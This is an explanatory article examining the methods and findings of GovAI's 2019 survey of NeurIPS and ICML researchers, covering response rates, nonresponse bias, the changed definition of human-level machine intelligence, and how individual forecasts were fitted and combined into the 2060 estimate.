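# GovAI's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers on AI progress and governance

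## What the survey was and where it came from

In September and October 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at the University of Oxford, surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of their field and how it should be governed. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, and most recent progress in AI comes from it. GovAI and its collaborators at American universities chose researchers from the author lists of two conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They emailed 3,030 people, and 524 answered at least part of the questionnaire. Most of those contacted had published at the 2018 conferences. A smaller group had taken a similar survey in 2016, and the team contacted them again to see whether their views had changed.

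The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes. Respondents estimated when machines would match people at almost all paid work and when AI would manage tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and they judged whether AI's long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad. They also rated how far they trusted governments, armies, companies and international bodies to shape AI in the public interest. Other questions covered AI safety, what researchers should publish, military work, and the countries respondents might move to. The headline forecast comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which combined the answers of the newly contacted researchers and found that, as a group, they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2060.

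### GovAI, the authors and the funders

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI, founded GovAI in 2018. According to GovAI, it grew out of two earlier groups, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017. In 2019 it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects.

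GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. According to the closing statement of its former host, the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and later declined to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and had grown to 40 full-time staff by the end of that year, with Ben Garfinkel as executive director.

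Six people co-wrote all three papers from the survey: Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Dafoe. Anderljung and Dreksler worked at GovAI. Kahn and Horowitz were at Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, and Zhang was a political scientist at Cornell when the first two papers appeared. Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology joined them for the paper on immigration, and Charlie Giattino of the data publisher Our World in Data joined them for the one on forecasts. By the time the forecasts came out, Dafoe was affiliated with both GovAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind was one of the companies whose trustworthiness respondents had rated in 2019.

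In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues list funding from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a grant from Open Philanthropy for Oxford's research on the global politics of AI, the Long-Term Future Fund, and fellowships from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and from the OECD. They also list a grant from the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Department of Defense pays for social science. Some of these funders have a known interest in the risks of advanced AI and one is a military body, which may matter when reading the results on safety and weapons. Nothing in the papers suggests that any funder influenced the results. The researchers also filed their analysis plan in advance with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, which makes it harder to pick results selectively afterwards.

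### The 2016 survey

Dafoe and Zhang had both worked on a similar survey in 2016, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, led with colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute and Yale. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at ICML or NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2015, and that 352 of them (21%) replied between May and June 2016. The central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. The journal version of the paper followed in 2018, and later writers on AI timelines cite it heavily.

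The survey's own results suggest that the 45-year forecast is only a rough measure. Grace and her co-authors asked a subset of respondents a logically similar question, about when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the 50% point back by more than 70 years, to 122 years away. Forecasts also varied with background. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia reached 50% at 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America reached it at 74.

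The 2019 team kept much of this design. They used the same two conferences, repeated 18 of the older survey's 32 milestones and its question about the effects on humanity, and contacted all 352 earlier respondents again. They gave newly contacted researchers a new central definition, while people who had answered in 2016 got the 2016 definition again. The new term, "human-level machine intelligence", requires machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a weaker requirement than the 2016 definition's "every task". Both the 2016 and 2019 terms are abbreviated as HLMI, so a date given for "HLMI" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the respondent read.

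The governance questions were modeled on a different survey, from 2018, in which Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about AI. The 2019 questionnaire asked similar questions so that the researchers' answers could be compared with the public's.

### Why ask conference authors

NeurIPS and ICML are among the most prestigious venues in the field, and a paper there shows that its author does current research. Their authors are also a clearly defined population, since anyone can look up the list of accepted papers. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give further reasons for caring what these researchers think. Researchers are close enough to the technology to notice new risks and devise technical remedies, and they can choose employers whose values they share. Zhang and colleagues expect them to help form norms for AI, as expert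 communities did for nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons. They cite the petition that more than 3,000 Google employees signed in the summer of 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer-vision project.

This is a good argument for asking researchers what they would accept or refuse, but a much weaker one for asking them to predict dates. Grace and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty, citing a long-running study in which political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. They replied that progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods even where single breakthroughs were not, and that the combined forecast of many people tends to beat that of one person picked at random. They added that many of their milestones fell within ten years, so events would show how reliable the forecasters were. "Forecasting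 AI Progress", the 2022 paper on the second survey, was more guarded. It conceded that leading experts in a subject do not necessarily make the best forecasts, and relied more on the argument that researchers' beliefs about timing may affect what they choose to work on, even if the dates turn out to be wrong.

### What it means to forecast a date

Both surveys asked each respondent for three points on a curve that shows the probability that an event will have happened by each future date. For example, someone might give human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, a 50% chance within 40 and a 90% chance within 100. The probability can only rise as the period gets longer, and a smooth line through the three points gives that person's cumulative distribution function, or CDF. The date usually quoted is the one at which the curve crosses 50%, which leaves an even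 chance that the event will come later or not at all. The respondent in this example would have no reason to be very surprised if human-level machine intelligence arrived in year 20 or year 70.

Each respondent gave the three points in one of two framings. In the fixed-years framing, respondents estimated the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. (People from the 2016 survey saw 40 years instead of 50, to match what they had seen before.) In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

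The choice of framing affects respondents' forecasts. A perfectly consistent forecaster who answers "40 years" when the question fixes the probability at 50% would answer "50%" when it fixes the period at 40 years. Grace and her colleagues found a framing effect in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies, and in 2019 the fixed-probabilities framing again produced earlier dates for human-level machine intelligence. Research on forecasting offers no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate answers. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues averaged over the two.

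### The three papers

The survey's results on immigration appeared first, in a paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in May 2021. A paper on ethics and governance followed in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that August, and the forecasts came last, in a preprint dated 10 June 2022.

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), the immigration paper, reports which other countries respondents thought they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to, for work or study, in the next three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58% chose it. The United Kingdom came next, chosen by 35% of non-residents, followed by Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). Few respondents chose China, but 53% of those who had taken their first degree there did. Among researchers in the United States, 37% did not think they were that likely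 to move to any other country, compared with 14% to 17% in China, Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom. Asked what matters in choosing a country, 91% selected professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, 60% personal relations there, 47% the ease of immigration or incentives to come, and 24% immigration difficulties where they currently lived. Among US residents, 69% considered visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom, 29% in Canada, and 10% to 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

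The American figures are fairly reliable because they are based on 209 residents. The Canadian and British samples are small, with 22 and 54 people, so 29% of the Canadian sample is only about six researchers. A likelihood of just over 25% is also weaker than a plan to move, and respondents could choose as many countries as they liked. They answered before the pandemic and before the US government suspended new H-1B visas, a main route for skilled workers, in June 2020. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought the suspension had probably made matters worse.

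The delay in publication is a more serious problem for the forecasts. The main round of the survey closed on 13 October 2019. A technical error had dropped some questions from part of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version, which respondents completed in March 2020. The preprint appeared in June 2022, two years and eight months after the main round closed. The forecast of 2060 therefore came from people who had not yet seen OpenAI's GPT-3 or DeepMind's Gopher, two large language models that wrote far better prose than anything the respondents could have tried in 2019. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the language milestones might already have been feasible when they wrote it, though they knew of nobody who had tested the new models on them.

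## Who was asked and who answered

The forecast of 2060 comes from 289 people, about one in nine of the new researchers the team contacted. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and counted 524 responses. They dropped 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities did not rise with time, and 2 who had entered unreadable text instead of a number. Of the remaining 296, 289 gave a usable forecast for human-level machine intelligence. The other seven presumably forecast only milestones.

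Of the 296 respondents, 198 had published at ICML and 108 at NeurIPS, including ten who had published at both. NeurIPS was the larger conference that year, so ICML authors are overrepresented. The paper does not break down the invitations by conference, so the imbalance could come from who was invited or from who replied.

The number of respondents also varies by question, because people could skip any question. In the governance paper by Zhang and colleagues, 430 people saw the question about which AI problems need careful management. Each of them saw only five of the 13 problems, so the average for any one problem is based on 147 to 179 people. The milestone forecasts are based on even fewer, an average of 36.5 people per milestone. Describing any single result as the view of 524 researchers is therefore a little misleading. For the governance paper's averages and regressions, Zhang and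 colleagues also replaced missing and "don't know" answers with the overall mean. This doesn't change the overall average, but it makes respondents look more alike than they were and pulls subgroup averages towards each other.

To encourage responses, the team held a lottery that gave one in ten respondents a $250 gift card. This averaged $25 per respondent for about 17 minutes' work, which would probably tempt a doctoral student more than a senior researcher at a technology company. Doctoral students were more likely to respond, but the papers don't link this to the gift card.

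The effect of the technical error that led to the corrected questionnaire of March 2020 is harder to assess. Only the forecasting paper mentions the error, and the methods sections of the other two papers give only the dates of the main round. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which questions were missing, how many people received the faulty version or how many of them answered the corrected one. The five-month gap hardly matters for forecasts that run over decades, but it could matter for milestones that respondents expected within two or three years and for any opinion that the first weeks of the pandemic might have changed.

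### A response rate of 17% or 20%

The forecasting paper gives a response rate of 20% (524 out of 2,652). In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues give 17% (the same 524 out of 3,030). They had already used the lower figure in the May 2021 preprint, and Zwetsloot and colleagues use it in the immigration paper, so it is not an error introduced in the journal version.

The larger total probably includes the people from the 2016 survey, whom both the governance paper and the immigration paper list among the groups contacted. If the 524 responses also include theirs, then 84 came from the 2016 group and about 440 from the new authors, whose response rate was then also about 17%. In that case, the response rate in the forecasting paper is everybody's responses divided by the number of new authors alone. Otherwise, all 524 were new authors and the survey had 608 respondents altogether, a total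 that appears in none of the papers.

If the first reading is right, the 228 people whom the forecasting paper removed include the 84 from 2016, many of whom did make forecasts, but in answer to the older question. The number of new authors who skipped the forecasting questions would then be closer to 130 than 214.

The totals still do not quite match. The 2,652 new authors and the 352 earlier respondents add up to 3,004, which is 26 short of 3,030. Overlap between the two lists cannot explain the gap, because it would make the combined total smaller, and the papers give no other explanation. The size of the 2016 group is also unclear. Grace and colleagues report 352 respondents but compare the backgrounds of 406 respondents with those of non-respondents, and the 2019 analysis of who answered a second time covers 472 people. Different rules for counting partly completed questionnaires might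 account for these differences, though neither team explains them.

None of this affects the forecasts much, but it matters for a claim the team makes in all three papers, that the survey had a higher response rate than the other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed. The 2016 survey had a response rate of 21%, so the claim is false on either figure. The team also claims that their survey had more respondents, which is true compared with the 2016 survey, since theirs had 524 and the 2016 survey had 352.

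### How respondents differed from the rest

A survey with a 17% response rate can still represent its population well if the people who reply are like those who do not. To see how alike they were, the team drew a random sample of 446 people who had not responded and looked up both groups in public sources.

| Characteristic | Respondents | Sampled non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
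| Current PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| First degree in Asia | 39% | 43% |
| First degree in Europe | 29% | 26% |
| First degree in North America | 27% | 25% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |

The h-index reflects both output and citations, so a researcher with an h-index of 15 has 15 papers with at least 15 citations each. Respondents were more junior and less cited than nonrespondents. The gaps in h-index, citations, PhD enrolment and academic work remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many differences at once, but the gaps in gender and region did not. In a regression that included all the characteristics, only a lower h-index and an academic job were still associated with responding.

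The table shows a surplus of academics among the respondents but no matching shortage of industry researchers, who made up almost the same share of both groups. Since one person can work in both academia and industry, the surplus probably reflects more respondents with two affiliations, or fewer with neither. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that surveys of AI talent commonly lean towards academics.

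In all three papers, the team concludes that they saw no "concerning levels of response bias". Their statistical test did find that responding was related to background (p < 0.001), so there was some bias in who answered. Whether it is concerning depends on whether people with different backgrounds also held different opinions. At a response rate of 17%, academics made up about 70% of everyone contacted and 80% of those who answered. If academics and other researchers differed by 20 percentage points on some question, correcting for the surplus of academics would move the overall result by only two points. In the forecasts, neither citations nor an academic job significantly predicted when a respondent expected human-level machine intelligence, but with 289 people those estimates are imprecise and a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

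The team's conclusion is reasonable for the traits they measured, but it has two gaps. Public records lacked citation figures for 17% of people and the year of the first degree for 21%. More seriously, the comparison covers everyone who answered any part of the survey, not the smaller group who made forecasts. Someone who thinks a date for human-level machine intelligence is unknowable, or that the whole question is silly, may well have skipped that part and answered the rest. The comparison with the 446 does not show whether such people were common.

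### What public records cannot show

Interest in the future of AI is an obvious reason to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it, and it is probably much more closely related to opinions on safety, weapons and regulation than h-index is. But university web pages don't show how interested a researcher is. Respondents were asked how familiar they were with AI safety research, but there are no equivalent data for the people who didn't respond.

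The possible error is large because so many people did not respond. Suppose that 60% of respondents favour some policy but only 40% of non-respondents do. Only about 43% of everyone contacted would then favour it, even though the survey showed majority support. There is no evidence of a gap that wide, but the team's check would not detect one between groups with identical ages, jobs and citation counts.

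People who worry about the social effects of AI may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the measured support for safety work and for reviewing papers before publication. The forecasts could be biased in either direction, since enthusiasts and worriers may both expect rapid progress, while people irritated by the hype might have replied so that they could predict a late date.

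Grace and colleagues were more careful about nonresponse bias in their 2016 survey. They noted that researchers with strong views might be more likely to take part, and they tried to limit the effect by keeping the survey to 12 minutes, promising confidentiality and leaving its content out of the invitation. They claimed to have ruled out large bias from the variables they had measured, but conceded that they could not rule out bias from others. The same wording would have suited the 2019 survey. The methods sections of the 2019 papers do not describe what the invitation revealed about the survey.

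The 2016 respondents were unrepresentative in much the same way. They averaged 2,741 citations, compared with 4,528 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1. A bias that is the same in both years largely cancels out when the two surveys are compared. It would not cancel out if the topic attracted a different kind of respondent in 2019 than in 2016, since AI had become much more prominent by then.

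Many AI researchers were never on the list. In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that authors at these conferences lean towards machine learning over other approaches to AI and towards theory over applications, and that industry researchers who build products seldom publish there. This may not matter much for the forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared their result with a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a wider range of specialists an almost identical question. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, close to the machine learning researchers' 2057. No such comparison exists for the questions on trust and military work, where an engineer at a defence contractor might answer very differently from a theorist at a university.

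### The people who answered twice

The panel had a higher response rate, as one would expect of people who had already taken a similar survey. Of the 352 people contacted again, 84 (24%) responded. After exclusions, the team could match 49 of them to their 2016 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, 27 in the fixed-probabilities framing and 22 in the fixed-years framing. There were 41 usable pairs for the milestones and 68 for the effect on humanity.

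These 49 people chose to respond both in 2016 and in 2019. They are 3% of the 1,634 researchers whom Grace and her co-authors originally contacted.

Of those who answered again, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer again. The panel also had more people with American degrees (28% against 15%), but only the difference for Asia was significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that no single characteristic predicted a second response when they considered all of them together. But the regression as a whole was significant, and with so few people and such closely related variables (country and region of the same degree), it would be hard to isolate the one responsible.

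The loss of Asian-educated respondents matters because they tended to expect earlier dates. This may partly explain why the panel's 2016 forecast was 2062, while the full 2016 sample's was 2058 by the same method. The loss matters less for the panel's purpose, measuring change, because each person's answers are compared with their own earlier ones. It would distort the measured change only if the missing people had revised their views differently from those who stayed.

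### Why the data are not public

The team did not release the individual answers. In the governance paper, they explain that they had promised respondents privacy and had told university ethics boards that they would not share them. They also thought the population was small enough for readers to identify people from their answers, which is plausible if each record combined a country, a type of employer and a citation count. They instead published breakdowns by demographic group in the appendices.

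This is a fair reason, but it means outsiders cannot reweight the answers to account for the people who did not respond, or test whether those who skipped the forecasts answered the other questions differently. They also cannot find out whether the 84 people from 2016 are among the 524.

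## How the human-level forecast was asked and combined

The 2060 date depends on what the 289 new respondents thought they were forecasting and on how the team combined their answers into a single curve. The 2019 survey differed from the 2016 survey in both respects. The new respondents read a new definition, while the panel reread the 2016 definition so that each person's two forecasts would be about the same thing. The team also changed its method of combining forecasts after filing its analysis plan.

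### The two definitions

The table shows the two definitions side by side. The 2016 wording comes from AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the 2016 survey's formal name.

| | Human-level (2019 wording) | High-level (2016 wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Who read it in 2019 | New sample | Panel |
| Share of tasks | Almost all (more than 90%) | Every task |
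| Which tasks | Those in the O*NET database | No list |
| Whom machines must beat | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | "Human workers" |
| Cost | No condition | Machines must be cheaper |
| What to ignore | Tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service | Aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror |
| Feasibility | Machines are "able to perform" the tasks | "Think feasibility, not adoption" |
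| Disruption | No instruction | Assume that science continues without major negative disruption |

The first difference is the largest. The 2019 definition would be met if machines outperformed people at 95% of the listed tasks, even if they were very bad at the other 5% and those included every task in a few occupations. Under the 2016 definition, a single task that people still did better or more cheaply would delay the date.

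The standard of comparison is also lower in 2019. A translation system that beats the median paid translator but not the best ones passes the 2019 test. Whether it passes the 2016 test depends on whether the reader takes "human workers" to mean typical employees or the leaders of their profession. The 2016 test also has a price condition, so a robot that folds shirts better than a shop assistant but costs ten times the assistant's wage would fail it, while still passing the 2019 test.

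O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is an American database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Using it gives "economically relevant" a definite meaning, and because the database covers manual jobs, respondents were forecasting robots as well as software. The 90% is less definite. Read literally, it is a share of the tasks listed, with no weighting by hours or wages, so a task that a few thousand people perform counts as much as one that fills the working day of millions. It also seems unlikely that many respondents opened the database.

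The words "in 2019" fix the standard that machines must meet. Under the 2016 wording, that standard can change, because machines would also have to outperform workers who have improved with better tools and people doing new kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues print the full 2019 definition only in their supplement. The shorter version in the body of the paper omits the year and the O*NET note, so anyone who quotes it is quoting a vaguer question than respondents answered.

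These differences mean that the 2019 definition of human-level machine intelligence should be met before the 2016 definition. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can almost certainly do 90% of the O*NET tasks better than the median worker of 2019, but the reverse does not follow. If the other instructions were the same, a consistent forecaster would therefore think the 2019 definition at least as likely as the 2016 definition to be met by any given date.

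The other instructions differed, and the one about disruption works in the opposite direction. The panel was told to ignore futures in which a war or other catastrophe halts research. The new sample had no such instruction, so its members could include those futures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 if science carries on normally, and a 10% chance of a disaster that would prevent it. Without the instruction, this person should answer 45%. On a curve like the one the team published, that change would make the 50% date about four years later. This shift is not negligible, though it is probably smaller than the gap between "almost all tasks, better than the median worker" and "every task, better and more cheaply".

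Respondents may well have paid no attention to any of this. In 2016, respondents gave far later dates for automating all "occupations" than for automating all "tasks". Since a difference that should hardly matter had such a large effect, answers may also fail to reflect differences that should matter.

Grace and colleagues had based the 2016 definition on one from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They deliberately made it more demanding, and noted that earlier surveys, with their easier targets, should have produced earlier dates. GovAI's 2019 wording, "almost all tasks" and "median human", falls somewhere between the two. AI Impacts (2022) did not adopt this change in the next questionnaire of its own series, but asked about every task, "better and more cheaply", and repeated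 the instruction to assume no major disruption.

### The questions about timing

The longest horizon in the fixed-years framing was 50 years for the new sample but 40 for the panel, which was answering the 2016 question again. Grace and colleagues report that the 2016 survey used 10, 25 and 50 years, but its questionnaire has 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence and 10, 20 and 50 for the automation of occupations. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 survey, also give 10, 20 and 40, so the figures from Grace and colleagues are almost certainly a mistake.

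The longest period in the fixed-years framing ended in 2069, so for respondents given that framing, the final curve is extrapolated after that date, including much of the stretch leading up to the published 90% point of 2107. The fixed-probabilities framing has no such limit, but some people may not have an answer for every probability. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never reach this level cannot honestly give a number of years for 90%, and can only leave the box empty or enter a huge number.

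Some people gave enormous numbers of years. Of the panel members who had answered in this framing, 27 could be matched across the two surveys. In 2016, their answers for a 90% chance had a median of 97 years and a mean of 11,315 years. Such large answers make an average of the stated years useless as a summary, and neither team combined the forecasts that way.

### From three answers to a curve

Respondents' answers could not be combined directly, because some people gave a probability for a set year, such as 2039, and others gave a date for a set probability, such as 50%. The team therefore first fitted a cumulative distribution function to each person's three answers.

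Zhang and colleagues add a reason that concerns how forecasts are judged afterwards. Suppose somebody gives an event a high probability of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July. If only the 7 July probability is scored, the forecast was wrong, though most people would call it a near miss. A full curve also includes a probability for 14 July and can get credit for it.

The team used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. With t as the number of years from the survey, the probability that the event has happened by then is

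F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ exp(−u/θ) du

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. Two numbers fix the curve. The scale, θ, is measured in years and stretches the time axis, so that doubling θ doubles every date. The shape, k, governs how the probability builds up. When k is 1, the event is equally likely to arrive in any year in which it has not arrived already, and the curve climbs fastest at the start. When k is larger, the curve stays low for a while and then rises in an S, which suits somebody who thinks that success within a few years is very unlikely.

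For each respondent, a computer searched for the k and θ that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers, a method called least squares. If a person gives a 10% chance within ten years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100, a curve with k of about 1.6 and θ of about 31 years gives 9%, 50% and just under 90% at those dates.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined how well gamma curves fitted the answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The typical fit was acceptable. When a curve could not match all three of a respondent's answers, it tended to match two and miss the third badly, and the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. For one respondent who put the chance at 90% after 150 years,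 the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

Adamczewski blames the least-squares criterion, which gives an error of five percentage points the same weight at every probability. Such an error hardly changes a forecast near 50%, but moving from 94% to 99% makes a real doubt negligible. He prefers log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, or a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. In his data, fixing the problem made little difference to the combined forecast. The 2019 team took its fitting step from the 2016 analysis, so the same distortion presumably affects some of its individual curves. It is harder to judge whether the distortion matters as little there, because Adamczewski combined probabilities, while the 2019 team combined the fitted values of k and θ.

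### Merging the curves

The team's main procedure, the median parameters method, pools respondents from both framings and takes the median of their k values and, separately, the median of their θ values. These two medians define the group's curve.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the two medians, but readers can estimate them from the published dates. A gamma curve with k of 2.5 and θ of 19 years reaches 10% after 15 years, 50% after 41 and 90% after 88. Counted from 2019, these match the published dates of 2034, 2060 and 2107. The curve also comes within a year of the published date at each 10% step from 20% to 80%, so the true medians must be close to these values of k and θ.

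The team calculated the confidence interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new group of respondents at random from the actual ones, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the group curve. The interval is the band that contains the middle 95% of the curves from 10,000 such draws. It shows how much the result depends on which people happened to be in the sample, but it doesn't account for people who declined to answer, the question wording, or the choice of a gamma curve. The spread from 2034 to 2107 instead describes how uncertain the combined forecast is about the date.

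The 2016 survey used the mean probabilities method, and the 2019 team filed a plan in advance to use it too. This method starts from the same individual gamma curves and averages all respondents' probabilities for each future year. If three respondents' probabilities for 2050 are 80%, 60% and 10%, the combined probability is 50%.

A hypothetical group of three people shows how far the results can diverge. The first expects success soon, the second has the k and θ that match the published curve, and the third is a sceptic. All dates are in years after the survey.

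| | k | θ | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 1 | 30 | 3 | 21 | 69 |
| Middle forecaster | 2.5 | 19 | 15 | 41 | 88 |
| Sceptic | 4 | 40 | 70 | 147 | 267 |
| Median parameters method | 2.5 | 30 | 24 | 65 | 139 |
| Mean probabilities method | – | – | 9 | 52 | 191 |

The median parameters method puts the 50% point at 65 years, although the middle forecaster of the three put it at 41. This happens because the method combines k from the middle forecaster with θ from the early one, a combination of views that none of the three holds. Taking the medians separately ignores that k and θ jointly determine each forecaster's curve, so a high k with a low θ can give the same 50% date as a low k with a high θ.

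The result even depends on which two parameters describe the gamma curve. Instead of k and θ, one could equally well use k and the average waiting time, which is k times θ. The three forecasters' average waits are 30, 47.5 and 160 years. The medians are then 2.5 for k and 47.5 years for the average wait, both of which belong to the middle forecaster. The group's 50% point drops from 65 years to 41, even though the individual forecasts are the same.

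Almost any method can give odd results with three people, but a sample of 289 is much steadier. More reassuringly, the two methods put the 50% point at nearly the same date in the real data. Zhang and colleagues call the agreement "remarkably close" and describe small variations around 2060 depending on the method. The peculiarities of the median parameters method therefore do little to weaken the headline date.

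The choice of method matters more at the ends of the curve. In the invented group, the forecast runs from 9 to 191 years under the mean probabilities method, but from 24 to 139 under the median parameters method. Zhang and colleagues also found a steeper curve with median parameters in their own data, and they reanalyzed the 2016 answers. Using mean probabilities, Grace and colleagues had found a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. With median parameters, the same answers give 10% by 2032 and 50% by 2058. The 50% date moves by only three years, but the 10% date moves by seven, which is large compared with the original nine. Anyone who uses these surveys to judge whether very advanced AI might arrive soon should therefore check which method produced the 10% figure.

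The mean probabilities curve is flatter because it includes disagreement between respondents. A few who expect human-level AI early raise the average in the first decades, and a few sceptics still lower it a century later. The median parameters method discards most of this disagreement, so its curve is closer to the uncertainty of one typical respondent. The better method depends on the question, but if the experts' disagreement is a sign that nobody knows, the forecast should include it.

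### Why the team left its plan

Zhang and colleagues changed their method after filing their analysis plan. I see little cause for suspicion, because they disclose the change, explain it, and report the planned analysis alongside the new one as a check.

The team writes that it chose the new method because there is evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts, and cites two works by Joe Tidwell, one of them with colleagues. Tidwell's dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (2017), compares ways of eliciting, modelling and combining forecasts of when something will happen. It finds that a few judgements from each person are enough to build an accurate curve, which is encouraging for a survey that asked for only three. But this evidence does not prove that the method suits the survey's question. Researchers can measure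 accuracy only on questions whose answers are already known, so they cannot yet test the method on forecasts that run for 40 or 90 years, made by people who disagree about whether the event will happen in their lifetimes.

They also say the calculation is simpler, and they give two statistical reasons for the method. Medians are less sensitive to outliers, so a respondent who writes 60,000 years has no more influence than one who writes 200. The method is also less prone to compression towards the middle. When several people each hold a different part of the relevant information, the average of their probabilities tends to be closer to 50% than their pooled knowledge would justify. If ten people each have independent grounds for putting something at 80%, the right combined figure is probably above 80%, but the average is still 80%.

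The argument about compression is sound when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. It is less convincing for machine learning researchers, who read much the same papers and disagree mainly about what the papers imply. Adamczewski also switched from the mean to a median for the 2023 data, but he took the median of everyone's probability at each date, not of the parameters. His method would give 41 years for the invented group of three. He found the same steepening, with the median curve below the mean in the early years and above it later. He had "very low" confidence that the change was an improvement, and preferred the median mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities at a given date or dates at a given probability.

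### The third method, and the possibility of never

As a further check, the 2019 team combined the forecasts using LOESS, or locally estimated scatterplot smoothing. This method plots all the answers by year and probability and draws one smooth line through them, fitting each stretch mainly to the nearby points, rather than fitting a curve to each person's answers. The team chose how closely the line should follow the points using a standard formula, based on the Akaike information criterion, that weighs closeness of fit against complexity. The advantage of LOESS is that it does not assume people's beliefs follow a gamma curve or any other particular form. It too gave a flatter line than the median parameters method.

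Zhang and colleagues concede that the gamma assumption treats every respondent as certain that human-level machine intelligence will exist some day, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Respondents never said they were certain. A person who gives probabilities of 5%, 10% and 20% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years may believe that the technology will take a long time to arrive or that it is probably impossible, but the fitted curve can represent only the first belief.

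The curve with k of 2.5 and θ of 19 years passes 99% in about 2162, which leaves a 1% chance for all later dates and for never combined. The 289 researchers probably didn't believe this, but the survey had no question that would have shown whether they did.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this feature partly explains why their main curve is so steep, and they advise caution about its distant end. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the mean probabilities method averages the same gamma curves and produces a flatter result. A respondent who doubts that the event will ever happen gets a curve that rises extremely slowly. That curve lowers an average for centuries, but in a median it counts only as one more value above the middle, so the respondent's doubt no longer shows in the result.

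## When the 2019 respondents expected human-level machine intelligence

The combined forecast of the 289 new respondents stretches over most of a century. Using the median parameters method, the curve reaches each 10% step by these dates:

| Chance | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 | 2054 | 2060 | 2068 | 2076 | 2088 | 2107 |

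Zhang and colleagues also list the probability at five-year intervals, including 1% by 2025, 5% by 2030, 18% by 2040, 34% by 2050 and 73% by 2080. As a group, respondents therefore thought human-level machine intelligence was about twice as likely to come after 2050 as before it. The probability rises fastest between 2040 and 2055, but by only about 1.6 percentage points a year, so 2060 is hardly more likely than the years around it. The probability reaches 25% in about 2044 and 75% in about 2082.

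### How much respondents disagreed

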